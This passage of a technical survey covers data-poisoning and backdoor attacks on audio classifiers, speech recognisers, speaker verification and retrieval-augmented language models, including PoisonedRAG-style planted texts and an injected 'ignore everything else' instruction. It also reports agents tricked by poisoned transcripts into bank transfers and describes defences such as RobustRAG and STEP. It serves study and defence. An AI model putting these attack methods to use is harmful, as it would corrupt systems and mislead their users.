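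*CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) counters backdoors that enter during pretraining by fine-tuning the finished model on clean pairs. The fine-tuning combines ordinary contrastive training with separate training of each encoder. The separate training weakens the link between the trigger and the false captions, because it gives the image encoder a task that doesn't involve captions. CleanCLIP reduced the success of a wide range of backdoors, and the developer doesn't need to know the trigger, the target label or the amount of poison. Bansal and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the image encoder on an ordinary labelled dataset weakened backdoors.

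CleanCLIP needs clean data. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman report that applying it during pretraining, with the poisoned pairs still present, can increase the attack success rate. Training the image encoder separately groups images with the trigger tightly together, which makes it easier for contrastive training to link the whole group to the false captions.

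## Changed labels and hidden sounds in audio training data

Many sound classifiers turn a recording into a spectrogram, a table of its pitches over time, and then run an image classifier on it. Attacks designed for pictures therefore often work on these classifiers too.

### How a recording becomes a picture

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, used 16,000 of them per second to train a classifier of traffic sounds. Software takes the first 25 milliseconds (400 measurements) and calculates how much energy they contain at each frequency. It then moves forward by 10 milliseconds and repeats the calculation, so a second of sound gives about 100 overlapping slices. A typical formula for the value in frequency band $m$ and slice $t$ is

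$$S(m,t)=\log\sum_{k} M_{mk}\left|\sum_{n=0}^{399} w(n)\,x(160t+n)\,e^{-2\pi i k n/400}\right|^2$$

where $x$ is the recording and $w$ fades each slice in and out at its edges. The inner sum measures the strength of the $k$-th frequency, and the weights $M_{mk}$ group the frequencies into bands. Dahme used 128 bands between 20 and 8,000 hertz. They follow the mel scale, on which low-pitched bands are narrow and high-pitched ones wide, roughly matching human hearing. The logarithm stops loud sounds from swamping quiet ones.

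A one-second clip becomes a table of about 128 by 100 numbers, which a neural network can process like a black-and-white photograph. Small filters slide across the table and respond to local patterns, such as the rising note of an engine. A recording with 16,000 measurements per second cannot represent any frequency above 8,000 hertz, so a trigger pitched higher than that never reaches the model.

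### Trucks relabelled as cars

The recordings came from *MELAUDIS* (Parineh, 2024), a collection of street sounds from Melbourne. Dahme used about 9,600 clips of single vehicles in six classes, including about 8,100 clips of cars and about 260 of trucks. The attacker can edit the label file and relabels some of the training trucks as cars, leaving the audio unchanged. The attack success rate is the share of correctly labelled test trucks that the trained network classifies as cars, averaged over three random seeds.

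| Labels changed | Share of all clips | Overall accuracy | Attack success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | "≈0%" |
| 48 | 0.5% | 87.6% | 95.7% (88.4–100%) |
| 96 | 1.0% | 87.4% | 94.9% (83.8–100%) |
| 192 | 2.0% | 86.4% | 95.7% (92.0–99.4%) |

Changing 48 labels made the network classify nearly every truck as a car without affecting its overall accuracy. A city using such a classifier to keep heavy vehicles out of a weight-restricted zone could not detect this failure from the accuracy figure.

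Dahme explains this with a bound on how far accuracy can fall. Overall accuracy $A$ is the average of the accuracies $a_k$ for each class, weighted by the share $\beta_k$ of test clips in that class:

$$A=\sum_k \beta_k a_k$$

If the attack changes the accuracy of only one class $j$, from $a_j$ to $a_j'$, all the other terms cancel and

$$A-A'=\beta_j\,(a_j-a_j')\le\beta_j$$

Trucks make up 2.7 percent of the clips, so a network that stops recognising them loses at most 2.7 percentage points of overall accuracy. The same arithmetic applies to rare objects in radar or thermal images. Dahme says that this bound holds for any network and any attack method, but it doesn't hold for every attack method, because an attack that also causes errors in other classes can lower accuracy further.

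### Whether the changed labels caused the errors

The bound is correct, but the experiment is much weaker evidence than it first appears. According to the preprint, 70 percent of the 260 trucks, or about 182, were in the training set. If the rest were split equally between a validation set and a test set, the test set had 39 trucks. The reported results fit this number. The 94.87 percent success rate in a second experiment is 37 out of 39, and whole numbers of trucks out of 39 also reproduce all three averages and intervals in the table. At the lowest rate, for example, the three networks would have classified 36, 38 and 38 trucks as cars.

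With the same split, the whole test set had about 1,440 clips. If the clean network had recognised the trucks, turning 37 of them into errors would have lowered overall accuracy by

$$\frac{37}{1440}\approx 2.6\text{ percentage points}$$

The table shows no drop. Dahme argues that a drop of 2.6 points would be hidden by the variation between training runs, but does not report that variation. The accuracies for the clean network and the two lower poison rates differ by only 0.2 points, so a hidden drop of that size is unlikely.

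A simple explanation is that the clean network already failed on most trucks. Always answering "car" would score about 84 percent, and the clean network scored only about 3 points more. The table lists its error on trucks as "≈0%", but this doesn't rule out the explanation. The figure is approximate, unlike the others in the table, and it counts only trucks called cars, so a network that called most trucks buses would also have a rate near zero. Alternatively, the clean network may have recognised trucks but mistaken some cars for trucks, and poisoning may have fixed about as many errors on cars as it added on trucks. Accuracy for each class would distinguish between these explanations, but the preprint doesn't report it.

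The result is also surprising given how few labels were changed. The 48 changed labels are 0.5 percent of all clips and about 0.7 percent of the training set, but 26 percent of the training trucks. As with Nightshade's poisoned pictures, the attacker has to outweigh the correct examples of the same class, and here 134 trucks kept their correct label. When a clip sounds unmistakably like a truck, about three quarters of the similar training examples were still labelled correctly, so a network would normally still classify it as a truck. An almost total collapse is easier to understand if the network could hardly tell trucks from cars in the first place.

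Changing more labels also made no difference, though it probably would have if the changed labels were responsible. The highest poisoning rate can't be as described, because it would require changing 192 labels, which is more than the number of trucks available. The results therefore show that the poisoned networks classify trucks as cars, but not that changing 48 labels caused this. Dahme acknowledges that the small number of trucks may partly explain the high success rate, and that the experiment covers only one small network.

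### Accuracy for each class

Whatever happened in this experiment, a developer can detect a real attack of this kind by measuring accuracy separately for each class. A drop from 35 of 39 trucks classified correctly to 2 of 39 would be obvious, even though such a small test set gives only a rough estimate. A confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class, would also show that the model was labelling the misclassified trucks as cars.

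The check requires test labels that the attacker hasn't changed and a baseline for comparison. A developer who sees 5 percent accuracy on trucks in the first model they train may blame the shortage of truck clips instead of an attacker. Measuring accuracy for each class also can't reveal a well-made backdoor, because ordinary test clips don't activate it. Dahme would instead stop the label changes before training by having each stage of the pipeline sign its files.

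### Why the added patch changed nothing

Dahme also tried to plant a backdoor by adding a bright 12-by-12-cell square to a corner of the relabelled trucks' spectrograms. The trained network classified 94.87 percent of test trucks as cars both with and without the square.

The network already classified 37 of the 39 trucks as cars, so a trigger had almost nothing left to change. Dahme's explanation is that the changed labels left too few good examples for the network to learn what a truck sounds like, but the result would be the same if it had never been able to recognise trucks. The test therefore can't show whether the network learned to respond to the square. Adding the square to buses or trams that the network recognised would have been more informative.

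The square is also a doubtful substitute for a hidden sound. It was added after the audio was converted to spectrograms, so this attacker needs access to them. Dahme calls the square inaudible, but every row of the spectrogram represents a frequency that people can normally hear, and a bright square lasting about 0.12 seconds means strong energy at some of those frequencies.

### Getting past a voice check

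Other researchers have planted backdoors that do depend on the trigger. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification*, attacked systems that check whether a speaker is who they claim to be, as a bank might do over the phone. The customer first enrols by recording $n$ utterances $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and the system averages their embeddings:

$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)$$

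It later accepts a new recording $x$ if the similarity between $f(x)$ and $v$ is above a threshold.

An attacker who poisons the training data usually doesn't know who will enrol, so they can't link a trigger to that person. Adding one trigger to recordings of many speakers doesn't work well either, because training pushes the embeddings of different speakers apart. When Zhai and colleagues tried it, the attack almost always failed in three of four settings. In the fourth it succeeded 99.5 percent of the time, but the model was so inaccurate that a developer would probably have rejected it.

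They had more success when they grouped the training speakers by similarity of voice into 20 groups and gave each group its own trigger, a quiet tone at a single frequency. The model learned to place each tone near one group of voices. The attacker then plays all 20 tones in turn and gets in if the customer's voice is close enough to any group. The poison rate was 15 percent, or about 850 recordings in TIMIT, the smaller of the two datasets. The table also gives the error rate, which is the average of the share of impostors accepted and the share of genuine speakers rejected.

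| Dataset and type of model | Attack success, clean model | Attack success, poisoned model | Error rate, clean model | Error rate, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, d-vector | 2.5% | 63.5% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| TIMIT, x-vector | 0.0% | 47.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| VoxCeleb, d-vector | 4.0% | 52.0% | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| VoxCeleb, x-vector | 0.8% | 45.0% | 11.3% | 15.7% |

These rates count an attack as successful if any of the 20 tones works, so a system that locks the account after a few failed attempts would presumably do better. *MASTERKEY* (2023) replaces the series of tones with a single trigger that resembles normal speech. *MASTERKEY* poisoned 53 models, tested the attack on each against 310 speakers who were not in the training data, and also tested it over the telephone network.

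Identification, in which the model picks a speaker from a fixed list, is easier to attack because the attacker knows the possible answers. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used clicking sounds to target up to 50 speakers at once, with success rates of up to 95.04 percent. Quieter clicks were harder to notice but less effective.

### Triggers that people can't hear or don't notice

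A trigger can be pitched too high for humans to hear. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas and Conti (2021) report that such a trigger had a 100 percent attack success rate on speech recognition with less than 1 percent of the training data poisoned. They also changed an Android app's answers by playing the trigger through the air. Because people can't hear the trigger, the attacker can make it as long as necessary.

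Poisoning training data with ultrasonic sound requires equipment that records very high frequencies and a model that keeps them. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) describes an earlier attack that works even if the model discards those frequencies. A microphone can pick up an ultrasonic signal as a lower-frequency sound, so the attacker puts that lower sound in the training data and plays the ultrasonic version later.

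Attackers can also hide a trigger in sounds that belong in a recording. *Bloodroot* (2025) uses an audio watermark, a faint signal that companies add to recordings to identify them, as its trigger and relabels 1 percent of the training examples. Ordinary watermarks made mediocre triggers, so the researchers retrained the watermarking program to produce better ones, penalizing loudness to preserve sound quality.

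*Hidden in Plain Sound* uses everyday background noises as triggers for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. According to *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), it also tests a countermeasure called voice activity detection, which finds the parts of a recording that contain speech. *You Are the Trigger* says this works because the trigger is unrelated to speech. It would do little against triggers that are properties of the speech. *Hidden in the Noise* (2025) used a speaker's emotion or speed as the trigger for audio language models, which answer questions about sound, and reports success rates above 95 percent with 3 percent of the data poisoned.

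The amount of poisoned data may expose an attacker even when the trigger is subtle. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) found that raising the poisoning ratio made the backdoor more reliable but gradually reduced accuracy on clean speech. The paper counted ratios of up to 0.6 as low to moderate, so its results are weak evidence about an attacker who controls one recording in a hundred.

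### Changing what a speech model writes

A speech recogniser produces a whole sentence, so a backdoor has to affect a sequence of words instead of a single label. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) studied a system in which an audio encoder passes embeddings through a small connecting network to a language model. The trigger was a 0.22-second click of a typewriter key, as loud as the speech. One click was enough to change the system's answer about the speaker's emotion, gender or age. Replacing the transcript with a fixed sentence required a click about every second, because each click affected only the nearby part of the recording.

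When 5 percent of the 360 hours of speech was poisoned (about 18 hours), the system output the attacker's sentence between 90.8 and 99.2 percent of the time, depending on the encoder. For the other tasks, 7.5 percent of the data was poisoned, and the attack's success rate ranged from 51.8 percent for one encoder on age to 99.4 percent for another on emotion.

The team then trained different parts of the system on poisoned data to see where the backdoor was stored. On transcription, the attack succeeded 95.9 percent of the time when only the encoder was poisoned, and never when only the language model was. If a developer took a poisoned encoder and trained the other parts on clean data, the backdoor disappeared for transcription, gender and age, but still worked 63.5 percent of the time for emotion. The researchers suggest that clean examples clearly contradict a false transcript, whereas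 a recording labelled "fear" could also sound angry.

*GhostWord* (2026) targets single words. The attacker finds where a chosen word occurs in a training recording, lays a short burst of noise over it and replaces the word in the transcript with another. A one-word change in a long transcript is harder for a reader to spot than a sentence unrelated to the recording.

Krčo and colleagues' backdoor responds to one person's natural voice, so it needs no added sound and the attacker doesn't have to be near the microphone. The attacker first trains the model to tell speakers apart, then fine-tunes it on recordings of the target with altered transcripts, mixed with correctly transcribed speech from other people. Two minutes of real recordings were enough when the team added 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning program.

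After a poisoning attack, the medium-sized version of Whisper wrote "I am hacked" for 90.2 percent of new recordings of the actor Judi Dench and 1.7 percent of clips of other speakers. In another version of the attack, the model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript. Language-model agents that received these transcripts made the transfer in up to 87.5 percent of cases in a simulated bank.

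This attacker controls the fine-tuning, which most poisoners can't do. Krčo and colleagues found that relabelling the target's recordings was enough to teach the model a fixed phrase without the first stage, but the model was then more likely to respond to the wrong people. After the full attack, Whisper got 13.2 percent of words wrong on FLEURS, a speech benchmark that the attacker hadn't trained on, up from 6.7 percent. A developer could notice that by comparing the model with the original on several datasets.

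### Through a loudspeaker, and after compression

A trigger that works in an audio file may fail when played in a room, where echoes, background noise and a cheap microphone all distort it. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of this problem, though it studies an attack on the model itself. Its hypothetical attacker downloads a speech model, trains a backdoor into it and publishes the altered copy. The attacker doesn't know what others will use the copy for, so the backdoor makes the model's embeddings useless whenever a siren sounds.

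The researchers fine-tuned the altered model for transcription, then played speech from one loudspeaker and a one-second siren from another, with both loudspeakers a metre from the microphone. The table shows the share of words transcribed wrongly in 204 recordings.

| Recording | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, as a file | 11.2% | 11.5% |
| Speech with siren, as a file | 13.8% | 99.9% |
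| Speech through a loudspeaker | 15.3% | 16.6% |
| Speech and siren through two loudspeakers | 24.8% | 82.7% |

Playing the sounds aloud weakened the attack only a little. The siren also caused errors in the original model when played aloud, so not all of the 82.7 percent is due to the backdoor. To keep real sirens from triggering the backdoor, an attacker can use a sequence of sounds instead. In a separate test, a beep followed by a bark raised the error to 81.9 percent, while a bark followed by a beep left it at 12.5 percent.

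In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors planted through training data. They played triggered recordings in a meeting room and captured them on three phones. The triggers were a tone, an environmental sound and the echo of a particular room. All three worked every time on speaker recognition and between 90 and 100 percent of the time on spoken commands. These percentages are approximate because there were only ten recordings for each combination of trigger, task and phone.

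There is less evidence about compression. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) studies images, where compression can weaken or erase an invisible trigger before training unless the attacker designs it around the compression format. Similar tests on audio are hard to find. Formats such as MP3 save space by discarding sounds people are unlikely to hear, so inaudible triggers are probably the most vulnerable, while audible ones such as a siren or a typewriter should survive.

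### Removing the backdoor or catching the trigger

Further training on clean data has the best record against these backdoors. Krčo and colleagues found that it removed their voice-activated backdoor. Disguising the speaker's voice before transcription also helped, but an attacker who knew of the defence could evade it.

Yun and colleagues' backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning on 10 hours of speech, but training the whole model on at least 80 hours, for about 13 times as long as usual, brought the error with the siren below 20 percent. Few tasks other than transcription have that much labelled data. Pruning, which removes the neurons most sensitive to the trigger, worked less well. Removing 60 percent of them cut the error with the siren from 98.4 to 37.3 percent but raised the error on clean speech from 11.4 to 23.4 percent.

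A developer who can't retrain the model can try to catch triggered recordings as they arrive. Wang and colleagues' detector, STEP, makes 26 altered copies of each recording and checks whether the model's answer changes. Some copies mix the recording with other speech, which should change the answer for a clean recording but often doesn't for one with a strong trigger. Others add mild distortions such as noise, echo or a slight change of speed, which shouldn't change the answer for a clean recording but can break a delicate trigger, such as the echo of one room. STEP learns the normal pattern of changes from clean recordings, so the defender doesn't need an example of the attack or access to the model's internals.

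In tests on seven backdoors, each planted by poisoning 20 percent of the training data (about 5,700 recordings in the main experiment), STEP missed an average of 4.5 percent of triggered recordings and flagged 4.5 percent of clean ones when set so that the two error rates were equal. By the same measure, an older detector that relies only on mixing averaged 13.5 percent, and it did worst on the room echo and on emotional speech. STEP also caught every successful attack in the meeting-room test.

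If 100 recordings out of 100,000 contained a trigger, STEP would flag about 95 of them and more than 4,500 clean ones. Wang and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker would struggle to evade it, because a trigger strong enough to withstand distortion will usually also dominate when mixed with other speech. They did not test this, and they haven't yet adapted STEP to transcription, where the model outputs a whole sentence and almost any distortion may change a word.

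## Poisoned documents and images in retrieval systems

An attacker who poisons training data has to wait for someone to train a model on it, and later training may undo its effect. Poisoning the documents that a trained model looks up avoids both problems. Looking up documents and then answering from them is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It lets a model use material that was not in its training data, such as this morning's news or a company's internal rules.

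### How a planted text reaches the answer

When a question $Q$ arrives, a RAG system gives every text $T_i$ in its store a score,

$$s_i=\text{sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T_i)\big)$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders that compute the embeddings of questions and texts (often one encoder does both), and sim is cosine similarity or a related measure. The system fetches the $k$ texts with the highest scores and passes them to the language model along with the question and an instruction to use them.

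*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) defines two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the text scores high enough to be among the $k$ fetched texts, because the model receives only those. The generation condition is that it leads the model to the attacker's answer, even if clean texts fetched with it support a different one.

Suppose a system fetches three texts for the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the attacker wants the answer "Tim Cook". With invented similarities, the ranking might look like this:

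| Text | Similarity | Fetched? | Supports "Tim Cook"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, with nothing after it | 0.97 | Yes | No |
| The question, then a false story about Tim Cook joining OpenAI | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| A clean article that names Sam Altman as CEO | 0.78 | Yes | No |
| The false story without the question | 0.74 | No | Yes |
| A clean article about OpenAI's early years | 0.61 | No | No |

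Only the text in the second row meets both conditions. If the model gives the attacker's answer only after seeing a planted text, the attack success rate is a product:

$$\text{attack success rate}=P(\text{fetched})\times P(\text{attacker's answer}\mid\text{fetched})$$

*Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) separately reports how often the system fetched a planted document and how often the model followed it. In one attack, the document contained an instruction to ignore everything else and give a chosen answer. The system fetched it 95 percent of the time, and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, followed the instruction in 68.4 percent of those cases, for an overall success rate of 65 percent. A similar model trained to reason before answering followed it in only 33.7 percent of cases, which halved the overall rate even though the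 system fetched the document just as often. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), two older attacks often did better than the paper's new attack at getting their documents ranked first, but changed fewer answers.

### Five texts among millions

PoisonedRAG was the first detailed attack of this kind on text. Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write a passage of about 30 words supporting a false answer. They checked that a model shown only this passage gave the false answer, and asked for another passage if it didn't. This took fewer than three requests on average. They then put the target question in front of the passage to make it more similar to the question, and so more likely to be retrieved. An attacker can do this without seeing the store, the encoder or the victim's model.

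They took 100 questions from each of three standard collections and planted five texts for each question. The table shows results for Google's PaLM 2 when the system fetched five texts. The last column shows the results when the system reworded the question before searching.

| Question collection | Texts in the store | Correct answers without attack | Attack success | Attack success, reworded question |
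|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 87% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 79% |

Five texts are about 0.0002 percent of the smallest store. The size of the store matters little, because a planted text competes only with the few texts closest to the question. With a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded 94 to 100 percent of the time.

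Zou and colleagues also tested the parts of their attack separately. On Natural Questions, planting only the question changed 3 percent of answers, although the system always fetched it. Planting the false passages without the question worked 69 percent of the time, because the system fetched only about half of them. But on HotpotQA, the false passages worked every time without the question, so an attacker can sometimes leave out the question, which could reveal the attack.

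The attack is hard to notice in ordinary use. Only 0.3 percent of 1,000 other questions led the poisoned system to fetch a planted text, and none of the answers changed.

These success rates were measured under conditions that favour the attacker. The attacker planted five texts and the system fetched five, so on Natural Questions about 96 percent of the texts the model read were planted. When the system fetched 50 texts, at most a tenth of them could be planted, and success on HotpotQA fell to 41 percent. Success was also lower, between 52 and 72 percent, against an agent that could search several times before answering. The attacker also has to guess roughly what people will ask.

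*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) criticises PoisonedRAG for needing planted texts to outnumber correct ones, and introduces CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one text per question. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, put CorruptRAG's reported success rate at 86 to 98 percent on the same three collections.

### Why simple filters fail

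Besides rewording questions and fetching more texts, Zou and colleagues tried removing duplicates by computing a SHA-256 hash of every text in the store and deleting any that matched. The attack's success rates did not change, because GPT-4 had written each planted text separately and no two were identical.

Another defence is a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable. It can catch strings of random characters, but PoisonedRAG's texts are fluent. Mohanty and colleagues quote areas under the curve of 0.25 for Natural Questions and 0.12 for MS-MARCO. The area under the curve is the chance that a random planted text has higher perplexity than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The filter did worse than guessing because the planted texts usually had lower perplexity than the clean ones.

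By the same figures, a filter that flagged unusually *low* perplexity would have scored 0.75 and 0.88. That might help against careless attackers, but anyone who knew about the filter could evade it by making the text a little clumsier. The measurements also need some caution because Zou and colleagues name cl100k_base as the model that computed perplexity, but it is a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and doesn't assign probabilities to them.

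### Three layers and an informed attacker

Mohanty and colleagues reasoned that an attacker can adapt to any single check but would struggle to pass three. Their system, TriShieldRAG, screens documents when they enter the store, ranks fetched texts by how trustworthy they seem, and has language models from three companies answer the question and compare results. It cut the attack success rate of the original PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions from 79 to 1 percent.

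They then simulated an attacker who knew about the screening. They removed the exact question from the front of each planted text and gave the document a plausible title. All 500 documents altered this way passed the screening, and the other two layers barely helped. The attack succeeded 62 percent of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 56 percent for a system with no defence. On HotpotQA the figures were 85 and 86 percent.

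On Natural Questions, the disguise did lower the attack's success rate against an undefended system, from 79 to 56 percent, presumably because texts without the question are harder to retrieve. A screen can therefore be worth having even if attackers know how to pass it, but the 1 percent figure is almost no guide to how safe the system is against those attackers.

The remaining layers failed together because all three models read the same fetched texts, so a set full of poisoned texts misled them all. Agreement between the models reached 0.96 in a setting where the attack succeeded nearly 99 percent of the time. The team had calculated that the system would be safe as long as less than half of the fetched texts were poisoned, but the limit they measured varied between collections and was as low as 21 percent.

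### Answering from each text separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each retrieved text separately and the answers are then combined. A planted text can then corrupt only its own answer. RobustRAG can sometimes prove that no planted text, whatever its content, would change the combined answer.

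The proof is easiest to follow for a multiple-choice question decided by vote. Suppose the system fetches $k$ texts and an attacker plants $k'$ of them, pushing out the $k'$ lowest-ranked clean ones. Count the votes from the clean texts that remain. If the leading answer has $v_1$ votes and the next has $v_2$, the attacker can add at most $k'$ votes to the second, so the leader is certain to win if

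$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot how much they can claim for a hotel night. The correct answer is $150, but some old pages list $120. The system fetches ten texts. Without an attack, their answers, from highest-ranked to lowest, are $150, $150, $120, $150, $150, $120, $150, no answer, $150 and $150.

| Planted texts | Clean votes for $150 | Clean votes for $120 | Lead | Worst result for $150 | Guaranteed? |
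|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | wins 6–3 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | wins 5–4 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | ties 5–5 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | loses 4–6 | No |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | loses 4–6 | No |

To make the chatbot say $900, which no clean page supports, an attacker needs five planted texts to win the vote 5 to 4. PoisonedRAG also used five. Knowing how the vote works does not help the attacker, because the proof already assumes the worst possible texts.

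A plain vote doesn't work when answers are free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. Xiang and colleagues instead extract keywords from each separate answer and count how many answers contain each one. They keep the keywords whose count reaches a threshold and have the model answer again using only those. To check whether a question is safe, they work out which keywords an attacker could push over the threshold, run the model on every possible combination of them, and record the worst answer.

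On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71 percent correctly without an attack, compared with 69 percent for an ordinary system. For 38 percent of the questions, it gave a correct answer that provably no attack within the assumed limit could change. In most experiments, that limit was one planted text among ten. Against actual PoisonedRAG texts and planted instructions, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90 percent to about 10 percent.

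According to the paper, the method can't help when planted texts outnumber useful clean ones, which can easily happen with an obscure topic. It also has more trouble with questions that require facts from several documents. Processing texts in small groups can help with this, but each planted text then spoils a whole group.

### Other filters tested by informed attackers

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports much worse results for RobustRAG. Attackers who replaced words with synonyms, paraphrased, or did both succeeded 73 to 80 percent of the time. These figures don't contradict the proof if the tests planted more texts than the proof allows for. They come from the developers of a competing defence, RAGDefender, which looks for groups of similar texts among those fetched. RAGDefender cut the success rate of one attacker who knew about it from 97 to 15 percent. It might do less well against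 CorruptRAG's single text, which has no near-copies to form a group with.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) filters texts by the model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each part of its input. A text that overrides all the others should attract an unusual amount of attention. Informed attackers succeeded 22 percent of the time on average and 35 percent at most. The test was small, with only 20 questions from each collection, but hard, because most were chosen from those on which earlier attacks had worked.

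*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) removes texts that contradict the others. An attacker who knows about this defence can write a milder falsehood to avoid an obvious contradiction, and this helped a little. When the planted document ranked 25th, the milder version passed the filter 12.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.3 percent for an ordinary attack. But it also did less damage to a system without a defence. Attackers may often face this trade-off, because a text has to disagree with the clean ones to change the answer.

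All these comparisons depend on how researchers count success. Zou and colleagues counted any response that contained the attacker's answer, which would include "Tim Cook is not the CEO". When they checked responses by hand, the rates were mostly within a few percentage points of the automatic ones. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran the same questions with and without poison, and with and without each defence. They found that defences sometimes introduced the attacker's answer where the undefended system had not given it. A single success rate doesn't show this, because cases where the defence removed the attacker's answer can offset those where it introduced one.

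### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Deleting a planted text removes its effect on later answers, so finding it after the attack is worthwhile. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, which starts from a question that produced a wrong answer. It fetches the texts closest to the question and uses a language model to judge which of them caused the wrong answer. It sets those aside, fetches the next closest, and repeats until it finds no more poisoned texts among the top results. This takes much less computation than searching millions of texts and is less likely to wrongly flag clean ones. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) proposes narrowing the search to the responsible characters within a text, so that an operator could remove one sentence from an otherwise useful page.

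Both methods can start only after someone doubts the answer, and people who ask a chatbot a question often don't know the answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes TRACE, a method meant to avoid this problem. It identifies the words in a document that would become the attacker's answer, without being told what that answer is. In the developers' own comparison, TRACE detected more poison than RAGForensics and took less time per question.

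### Changing only the caption

Some systems search pictures as well as text. Each picture is stored with metadata, meaning a caption, tags or a description. An online shop might control its product photographs carefully but let sellers write the descriptions. *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) describes MM-MEPA, an attack for this situation that leaves every picture untouched.

The retriever uses encoders like CLIP's, which give questions, pictures and captions comparable embeddings. It scores an entry by a weighted average:

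$$\text{score}=\alpha\,\langle e_q,e_{\text{img}}\rangle+(1-\alpha)\,\langle e_q,e_{\text{meta}}\rangle$$

Here $e_q$, $e_{\text{img}}$ and $e_{\text{meta}}$ are the embeddings of the question, picture and metadata, the angle brackets denote similarity, and $\alpha$ sets how much the picture counts. The attacker can't change the picture's part of the score, so the attack targets the metadata. A language model writes many false captions for a target question. The attacker discards those whose similarity to the picture is below a threshold and plants the remaining caption most similar to the question.

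Edemacu and Shokri planted one false caption for each question in two collections, MMQA (230 questions) and WebQA (2,511). They tested four retrievers and two models that answer from pictures and text, BLIP-2 and LLaVA. The system fetched one entry per question for MMQA and two for WebQA.

| Retriever | MMQA: poison fetched | MMQA: attack success (BLIP-2, LLaVA) | WebQA: poison fetched | WebQA: attack success (BLIP-2, LLaVA) |
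|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 40.4% | 50.0%, 40.1% | 89.1% | 64.5%, 52.4% |
| FLAVA | 38.3% | 48.0%, 36.6% | 89.1% | 63.9%, 51.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 43.5% | 53.0%, 40.1% | 94.1% | 66.7%, 54.7% |
| SigLIP | 86.5% | 91.6%, 73.3% | 11.4% | 25.4%, 24.2% |

The paper's headline figure of 91 percent comes from one combination, SigLIP with BLIP-2 on MMQA. Even before the attack, SigLIP found the right entry for only 15.2 percent of MMQA questions, compared with 96.5 percent for CLIP, so the poison had little competition from correct entries.

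In several rows, the attack also succeeded more often than the system fetched the poison. With SigLIP on WebQA, the poison reached the model for 11.4 percent of questions, yet the success rate was about 25 percent. The metric counts any answer that appears somewhere in the false caption, so a short answer can match by chance. Edemacu and Shokri don't report how often this happens without poison. The loss of accuracy is better evidence. The share of correct answers fell by 12 to 27 percentage points on MMQA and by about 30 or more on WebQA, except with SigLIP, where it fell by about 4.

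This attack leaves the picture unaltered, so its hash matches the original and software that looks for edited pixels finds none. Comparing the picture with its caption doesn't help much either, because the attacker has already discarded captions that fit badly. On MMQA, the similarity scores of clean and false captions overlapped heavily for all the retrievers. Rewording the questions barely helped, reducing the highest attack success rate from 91.6 to 87.1 percent. A hash that also covered the metadata would reveal a changed caption, but not a false caption on a new entry.

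*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put the false information in the image and left the captions and other text unchanged. The attack succeeded 40 to 65 percent of the time against stores of 30,000 entries, and it worked even on models that could answer the question correctly without retrieval. Systems that store both images and text therefore need to check both.

Like PoisonedRAG, most of these attacks require the attacker to anticipate the question. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this point about earlier work and studies an attacker who doesn't know what doctors or patients will ask.

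Published attacks on searchable stores of speech or other sound are hard to find. Such attacks would have to meet the same two conditions. A system that transcribes recordings before storing them would presumably be open to the text attacks too, since a contributor could record themselves reading a false passage.

### The Pravda network

Outside the laboratory, the best-known suspected case involves the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites unrelated to the newspaper. According to Meduza (2025), the network only republishes material from Russian state media and similar sources. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of the network's sites. Publishing millions of pages for so few readers makes more sense if the pages are meant for software. Researchers who studied the network call this tactic "LLM grooming" in *Russian networks flood the Internet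 with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

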